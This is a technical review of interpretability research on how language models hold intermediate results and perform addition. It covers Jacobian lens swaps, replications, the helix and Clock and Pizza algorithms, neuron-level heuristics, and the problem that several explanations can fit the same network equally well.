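| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top prediction |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top prediction |
| 7 for another number | Varies | Implied answer rose, but 49 stayed on top |
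| 4 or 17 for another number | Varies | Almost no effect |

Inserting 63 led to two different answers depending on which number it replaced, and neither answer was 63. Later layers must therefore have operated on the inserted number instead of repeating it. The swap with "tripled" extends this result by replacing an operation instead of a number. The model seems to combine the multiplication sign and the 2 into a single instruction to double.

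The swaps show much less about how Sonnet gets 21. Since swapping 4 or 17 did almost nothing, Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the first addition happens outside the lens directions. In an attribution graph they built with lens directions as nodes, most of the influence on the answer also passed through the part of the activations that these directions don't capture. The next section compares rival accounts of how models add.

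### Nanda's review

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the paper, including Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind. His review appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Nanda is convinced by the evidence that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, and sees the lens as a useful but imperfect way to read it.

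The review includes a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, carried out with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. The results were mixed:

- The tests on other languages and on typos replicated.
- A test on word associations had poor scores. Nanda still counts it as a success, because the dataset allowed only one right answer and related words ranked much higher than others.
- In two-step recall, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better.
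- The tests on rhyme and arithmetic failed. Nanda says this could be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen being a weaker model.

The result for two-step recall matters because Nanda raises an alternative explanation. Given a prompt for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model might detect something French and something about capitals at the same time, then add the two to get "Paris". It could do this without identifying France and then looking up its capital.

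A small example shows how a swap could still seem to work. Let the four entries of a vector stand for French, Chinese, capital and country:

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| France | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| China | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| Paris | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Beijing | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

If the activation is the vector for "Paris", the swap formula gives amounts of 2/3 for "France" and −1/3 for "China". Exchanging them subtracts one "France" and adds one "China", which gives exactly the vector for "Beijing". The answer changes as if the model had looked up China's capital, even though it did not. Nanda also considers a simpler version, in which the directions for "France" and "Paris" are similar, so patching one partly patches the other.

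Both explanations predict that swapping countries and swapping capitals will work about equally well in the same layers. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept was much more effective in the earlier layers, so Nanda considers both explanations unlikely for that model. In Qwen, the two swaps worked about equally well on some of the prompts Nanda examined. Nanda suspects that the facts Qwen could recall were too easy and had this additive structure, so the Qwen result is poor evidence for two separate steps. An additive explanation also seems less natural for the spider prompt, since many animals have six legs and "6" has no special connection with ants.

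Nanda finds the experiments on rhyme and arithmetic especially convincing, along with one in which the model decides whether to repeat its last choice. But rhyme and arithmetic are the two tests that failed in Qwen. So far, the evidence that a model carries out several steps in order comes from Anthropic's own models. Nanda adds that the three numbers may be less clearly separated than they look, because the paper reports only some of the layers.

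Results from smaller open models suggest that the lens can work on them, but less reliably. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article with its own small experiment, applied it to Gemma 3 4B. On a prompt about the animal that spins webs, the lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22–24 of 34. *MicroLens* (2026) tried swaps in a version of the same model trained to follow instructions. On a prompt asking for the opposite of "undue", swapping in "rural" made the model answer "urban", but only at layers 18–20. By layer 21, information about the word had already passed to later tokens. For another pair of words, the swap failed at every layer because the lens detected one of them only after this point.

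*J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* found that the Jacobian lens ranked the right answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. The logit lens is a simpler method that treats a middle-layer vector as if it were the final one. Refitting the Jacobian lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference. Gurnee and colleagues had also found their lens worse than the logit lens at predicting Sonnet's next token through most of the network, but better at revealing intermediate concepts. They say they don't know how the representations depend on a model's size.

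The method takes little enough compute that others can test it. According to Nanda, fitting a lens on four prompts for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs. The result seemed reasonable, though the team didn't check it very carefully.

### Variables and operations

Nanda distinguishes between interpretability methods that find the variables a model stores, such as "spider" or 21, and methods that find the operations that compute them. Nanda places the Jacobian lens firmly in the first group and says it reveals little about how the model computes these variables, beyond what researchers can infer by reading and changing them.

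The spider swap supports a claim about a variable, and the arithmetic patches are good evidence about order. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" shows which operation the model applies to 21, but not how any attention head or MLP does the doubling. Gurnee and colleagues also say that they haven't identified the mechanism that puts a concept into the lens directions.

Nanda's team may have found another case where a stored variable represents an operation. In Qwen, Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" and "this sentence" often appeared in the lens after ambiguous text, such as a line that might be prose or poetry. Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to recognise puns or continue a rhyme. For example, it responded to "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" with a list of health benefits instead of treating it as a joke. Nanda guesses that the tokens represent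 a routine for resolving ambiguity, but calls the results preliminary. Ablating the tokens had little effect, and steering at any single position did not work, so they may only signal that the text is confusing.

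## Addition in several models, and whether patching can choose between rival accounts

Patching showed that Opus 4.5 works out 21, 42 and 49 in that order, but not how it adds 4 and 17 to get 21. Between October 2024 and March 2025, three research groups published three different explanations of how language models add, though all of them used causal interventions.

### Helices and rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them right.

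They propose that a model represents a number by its position on a straight line and on four circles. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and on the circle with period *T* the number *a* has the coordinates cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*). A line and one circle together make a helix, so they call the whole structure a generalised helix. It has nine coordinates, one for the line and two for each circle.

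To add two numbers on a circle, the model would add their angles, which is why this is known as the Clock algorithm. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Combined angle | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Last two digits are 95 |

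The line then distinguishes 95 from 195. In principle the last circle and the line would be enough, but neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would give the wrong answer. They are 36° apart on the circle with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use several circles to protect against such errors.

To test the helix, they ran the model on a sum with a different first number and patched the residual stream at that number's token with the value their fitted helix gives for the original number. In GPT-J this raised the logit of the original answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real clean activation. The nine directions that capture the most variation gave 6.13, and a polynomial with as many terms gave 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order didn't work. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses something close to a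 helix to represent the numbers it adds. On some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the nine directions, so it probably isn't the whole representation.

They then traced the computation in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy both helices to the last token. MLPs 14–18 build a helix for the sum, and MLPs 19–27 turn it into an answer. Patching 20 of the 448 heads had 84% of the effect of patching all of them, and patching 11 of the 28 MLPs had 95% of the effect of patching every MLP.

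The missing piece is the rotation itself. Adding angles requires products of the two numbers' coordinates:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

Kantamneni and Tegmark expected to find something like this rotation in the MLPs but could not isolate it. Their patches are therefore evidence for the rotation's inputs and outputs, but not for the rotation itself. The helix for the sum also fitted Llama less well than the other two models, and they say the Clock could be "one method of an ensemble".

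GPT-J's mistakes give some further evidence. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46% were exactly 10 too low and 28% were exactly 10 too high. These errors were no more common on sums that need a carry. If the model added digit by digit, as people do on paper, we might expect more answers that are 10 too low on those sums, because of missed carries.

### Many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that models have no single procedure for arithmetic. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and Llama 3 8B and 70B.

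The study began with an ordinary patching sweep. In Llama 3 8B, the sweep identified a few attention heads that copy the numbers and the operator to the last token, and MLPs in the second half of the model that produce the answer. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96. However, that score is the right answer's logit as a share of the highest logit, so a circuit could score well and still give a wrong number the highest logit.

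Then they patched single neurons. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%), or 3,200 for each operation, were enough for the model to answer correctly. Many of these respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. On "226 − 68 =", for example, one neuron is active because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to properties such as the first number being even. No single neuron identifies 158, but together the neurons raise its logit the most. They call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

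A program matched 91% of the important neurons to types of rule that the researchers had defined. To check that the rules matter, they ablated all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy fell more on prompts where the rule applied than on other prompts, dropping by an average of 29 points from 95%. They also ablated neurons chosen only by which rules should apply to a given prompt. In both small and large models, this did far more damage than ablating the same number of important neurons whose rules did not apply.

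One of their predictions was that the model might make mistakes on prompts to which too few rules apply, but the prompts it got wrong had more applicable neurons on average. The neurons' total push towards the right answer was slightly weaker on those prompts, which fits the account but explains little.

These experiments show that neurons with narrow roles perform much of the computation. They don't show that the rules are unrelated, because thousands of rules could all come from one underlying structure, such as a set of circles.

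### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced the sum 36 + 59 with an attribution graph, the method they used for the capital of Texas. The graph has two main paths that run in parallel:

- *Rough size.* Features for "something near 36 plus something near 60" activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- *Last digit.* Features for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.

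The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the two paths together give the answer. The graph has no step in which the model carries a 1. But when asked how it got 95, Haiku described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. Haiku's description of its method is poor evidence of how it adds.

When the Anthropic team suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the whole last-digit path weakened but the rough-size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Suppressing the feature for 9 instead gave 91. Together, these answers don't fit the idea that the model added the remaining digit to itself, which would explain the 8 in 98 (9 + 9 = 18) but would have made the second answer end in 2 (6 + 6 = 12).

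Swapping features gives clearer evidence. Haiku can complete a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* with its year, 1995, which is the volume number plus 1959. The same "6 plus 9" features were active here, although the text contains no explicit addition problem. Replacing them with "9 plus 9" features changed the year to 1998. These features therefore affect the last digit as expected in at least two very different contexts.

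There is a mathematical reason to expect an intermediate step like "6 plus 9". Suppose a neuron's input is one amount that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. Then

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

If the neuron is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the neuron must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 and can't respond only to sums of 5. The model therefore needs at least one more step, but this step doesn't have to be a lookup table. Cross-layer transcoders tend to favour lookup tables, as the experiments on two-step networks showed, so the method may have influenced the researchers' findings.

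### Different algorithms or different descriptions

| Account | Models | Main intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Patch in a fitted helix for one number | 7.21 of 8.34 logits restored in GPT-J |
| Narrow rules (Nikankin and colleagues) | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B | Ablate all neurons of one type | Accuracy down 29 points where the rule applies |
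| Two paths (Lindsey and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Replace "6 plus 9" with "9 plus 9" | 1995 becomes 1998 |

The disagreement can't be only about different models, because the first two groups both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

Much of it is about the level of description. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the vectors that neurons read, while Nikankin and colleagues describe the neurons. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could get its input from the circle with period 10:

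input = cos(2π(*a* + *b* − 5)/10)

This is highest when *a* + *b* ends in 5, and the neuron's activation function can cut off the lower values. The neuron would then look like a narrow rule on a plot of the two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted formulas of this kind to about 4,600 neurons in GPT-J. With the fitted inputs, the model performed about 75% as well as with the real ones. In Haiku, the last-digit path could likewise use the circle with period 10, and the rough-size path could use the line. The match is incomplete because the Anthropic team also found features for numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 95, which don't have a simple description in terms of circles.

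The two accounts differ on the operation that turns 6 and 9 into 5. In one it is a rotation, which applies the same formula to every pair of digits, and in the other it is a lookup table, which has a separate entry for each pair. Patching a number's helix changes the operation's input, and patching the sum's helix replaces its output. Both accounts predict the same answers in either case.

A better test would move the 6 to a point halfway between 6 and 7 on its circle and measure how far the sum moves, for every possible second number. The sum should always move by half a step if the model uses a rotation, whereas with a lookup table it should stay at the old digit or jump to the next one, perhaps at different points for different pairs. Another test would ablate the "6 plus 9" features and test every sum. If these features are an entry in a table, the model should get worse only at sums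 with those last digits. The published interventions on 36 + 59 use a single sum, so they can't show whether other sums are affected.

Even these tests might give a mixed result. A rotation requires multiplication, which many neurons that each cover a small part of the circle can approximate closely. If a model works this way, "rotation" and "lookup table" would both be reasonable descriptions of the same weights, one coarser than the other.

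Newer experiments suggest that models also differ. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identified 28 MLP neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that use circular features to compute a sum. Steering those features required multiplying the intervention by 10, which suggests that other parts of the model also contribute. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) steered along the circles in two models. The intended number became the top prediction 52% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B but only about 5% of the time, close to chance, in Gemma 4 12B, although the circles were visible in both models. When the researchers searched Gemma with DAS, most of the effect came from directions outside the circles. Finding a circle in a model's activations is therefore not enough to conclude that the model calculates with it.

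### Two ways to add on a circle

In very small networks, researchers can check a proposed algorithm against all the weights. Nanda, Chan and colleagues did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) for modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing *a* + *b* by a fixed number. A follow-up, *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), describes their network as a one-layer transformer that added modulo 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues found that the network places numbers on circles and combines them with trigonometric identities, and they confirmed this from the weights and activations and by ablating individual frequencies. This is the original Clock algorithm, which Kantamneni and Tegmark later looked for in language models.

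A few months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found a second algorithm. They compared a network with normal attention to one that always attends equally to both numbers. Both learned the task and placed the numbers on circles, but only the network with normal attention used the Clock. The other averaged the two numbers' positions, which gives a point inside the circle, and then identified which slice of the "pizza" contained that point.

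For example, 1 + 3 and 8 + 8 both give 4 on a 12-hour clock. The average position of 1 and 3 on the clock face is in the direction of 2, and the average position of 8 and 8 is at 8, directly opposite 2. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its average on the line through 2 and 8, so the line identifies the sum. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 5 and 11. They also add up to 4, but their average is at the centre, where the lines for all the sums meet.

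If *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the logit for a possible answer *c* is, up to scaling:

- Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))
- Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula depends on how far apart the two numbers are. On the clock face, it is 0.87 for 1 and 3, and 0 for 5 and 11. Whenever the factor isn't zero, both formulas favour the same answer, so patching one number's circular representation from another run should produce the same new answer in either network.

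Zhong and colleagues distinguished the networks by testing where the formulas differ:

- They measured how small changes to each number's vector affect the logits. A network that only uses the average should respond in the same way to both. The similarity was 99% in the Pizza network and 33% in the Clock network.
- They compared the logits for right answers. In the Pizza network these depended strongly on *a* − *b*, as the extra factor predicts.
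- They kept only one circle in the Pizza network. Its accuracy fell to 33%, and the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

With three circles, the Clock network was always right and the Pizza network's accuracy rose to 91%, because numbers that are opposite each other on one circle usually aren't on another.

Gradually changing the strength of attention produced a sharp switch from one algorithm to the other, and some networks may combine the two. Many used neither cleanly. Of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly, only 34% placed the numbers on clear circles. If tiny networks that behave identically can differ this much internally, we shouldn't assume that Haiku and GPT-J add in the same way.

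Whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms also depends on the level of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. They are different algorithms by the definition used here because they combine the two numbers with different operations. But someone who only cares about which partial results the network combines at the end could reasonably call them the same.

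Researchers can make the opposite mistake and take a familiar algorithm for a new one. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number had seemed to use a messy method unlike the one for addition. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this was because researchers had analysed them in coordinates suited to addition. More suitable coordinates reveal that the networks turn multiplication into addition of exponents. For example, modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3²⁺³ = 3⁵, which is 5, the same as the remainder when 12 is divided by 7.

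### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

For modular addition, researchers had to think of the Pizza algorithm before they could test for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) instead used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They wanted to know whether the usual causal tests leave only one.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute this as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". They listed 56 such formulas that could fit in a network of this depth.

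They did two searches, one starting with circuits and the other with algorithms. In the first, they ran every possible part of the network by itself and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 valid interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. In the second, they took two of the formulas and searched for groups of neurons that could hold their intermediate variables. Both formulas reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

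As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the analysis started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but more than one remained.

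These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count the same formula in different neurons as a different explanation, and many of the 85 circuits must overlap. They also accept any circuit that works by itself, without the completeness test that Wang and colleagues used for GPT-2 small. But none of this accounts for the two formulas that both scored 100%. Sutter and colleagues proved that unrestricted maps can make almost any algorithm fit, and the XOR network shows a related problem in a case small enough for the explanations to be counted.

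It is less clear how much this matters for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from the noise added in training), so few interventions could separate the formulas. A model that adds numbers up to 99 allows far more interventions. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

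### Is one explanation enough?

Méloux and colleagues consider several responses. Researchers could prefer the smallest circuit, but in these experiments size didn't single out one explanation, and it seems arbitrary to reject an algorithm because it needs one more neuron. They could require an explanation to account for every part of the network and give a causal reason for any part it leaves out. They could require it to pass several kinds of test. Or they could accept that more than one explanation may remain, as physicists do with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which make the same predictions.

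A less strict view is that an explanation only has to help people predict and control the model. If two XOR formulas both do this, it hardly matters which one is really there. Méloux and colleagues interpret the dispute over dormant pathways in this way. They suggest that Wu and colleagues could defend the directions that DAS found as useful for predicting and changing behaviour, whether or not the model normally used them.

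This reply works as long as the rival explanations agree on the cases people care about, but for addition they may not. To repair a mistake on sums of numbers ending in 6 and 9, someone could edit one entry in a lookup table, but changing a rotation would affect other sums too. The Clock and the Pizza also predict different failures when a circle is damaged. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about methods that researchers judge only by their practical results. They argue that causal inference is useful because it can specify when a success should carry over to new conditions.

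In "Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise", they classify the evidence from circuit discovery as the effect of a particular ablation on particular prompts, which does not establish a unique location. It helps to separate three claims that papers often run together:

- A component is *sufficient* to change the behaviour if patching it changes the output.
- It is *necessary* if the behaviour fails without it.
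- An explanation is *unique* if no other explanation passes the same tests.

Each of the 85 circuits in the XOR network is sufficient to compute the function, so none is unique. A neuron is necessary only if all 85 contain it. Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so a successful patch gives little information about how many other circuits would also have worked.

Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state which explanations their interventions can't tell apart, a set they call an equivalence class. They compare such explanations to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though one is magnetised, so only a magnet reveals the difference. In GPT-J, patching helices leaves rotation and lookup tables in the same class. Moving a number half a step along its circle might distinguish them.

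They also use Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which separates observing a correlation, intervening, and asking what would have happened in a specific case under a different intervention. Evidence from a lower rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. Experimenters can usually test claims on the top rung by rerunning a prompt with the intervention, so the harder problem is knowing which of the many possible interventions to try.

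Lin and Liu audited ten papers and propose a reporting rule modelled on standard practice in econometrics. A paper should state whether its claim is causal, explain what justifies that claim, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and say how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. They mainly object that researchers use a good score as a substitute for this. A faithfulness of 0.96 shows that a circuit reproduces the behaviour, but not that the model uses the circuit in the way the paper describes. They judged that five of the ten papers made this substitution fully and three partly. Three of the ten partly checked how sensitive their claims were to the assumptions, and none included a full test that could have refuted them.

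The second audit, of thirty papers, is harder to interpret because the two people who independently coded the papers agreed only 57% of the time on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.26, where 1 is perfect. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but the coding rules may also be unclear.

Disclosure would make the gaps easier to see, though it wouldn't settle how GPT-J adds. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that they could not isolate the rotation and that models may also use other methods, but they say this near the end of the paper, and neither point appears in the abstract.
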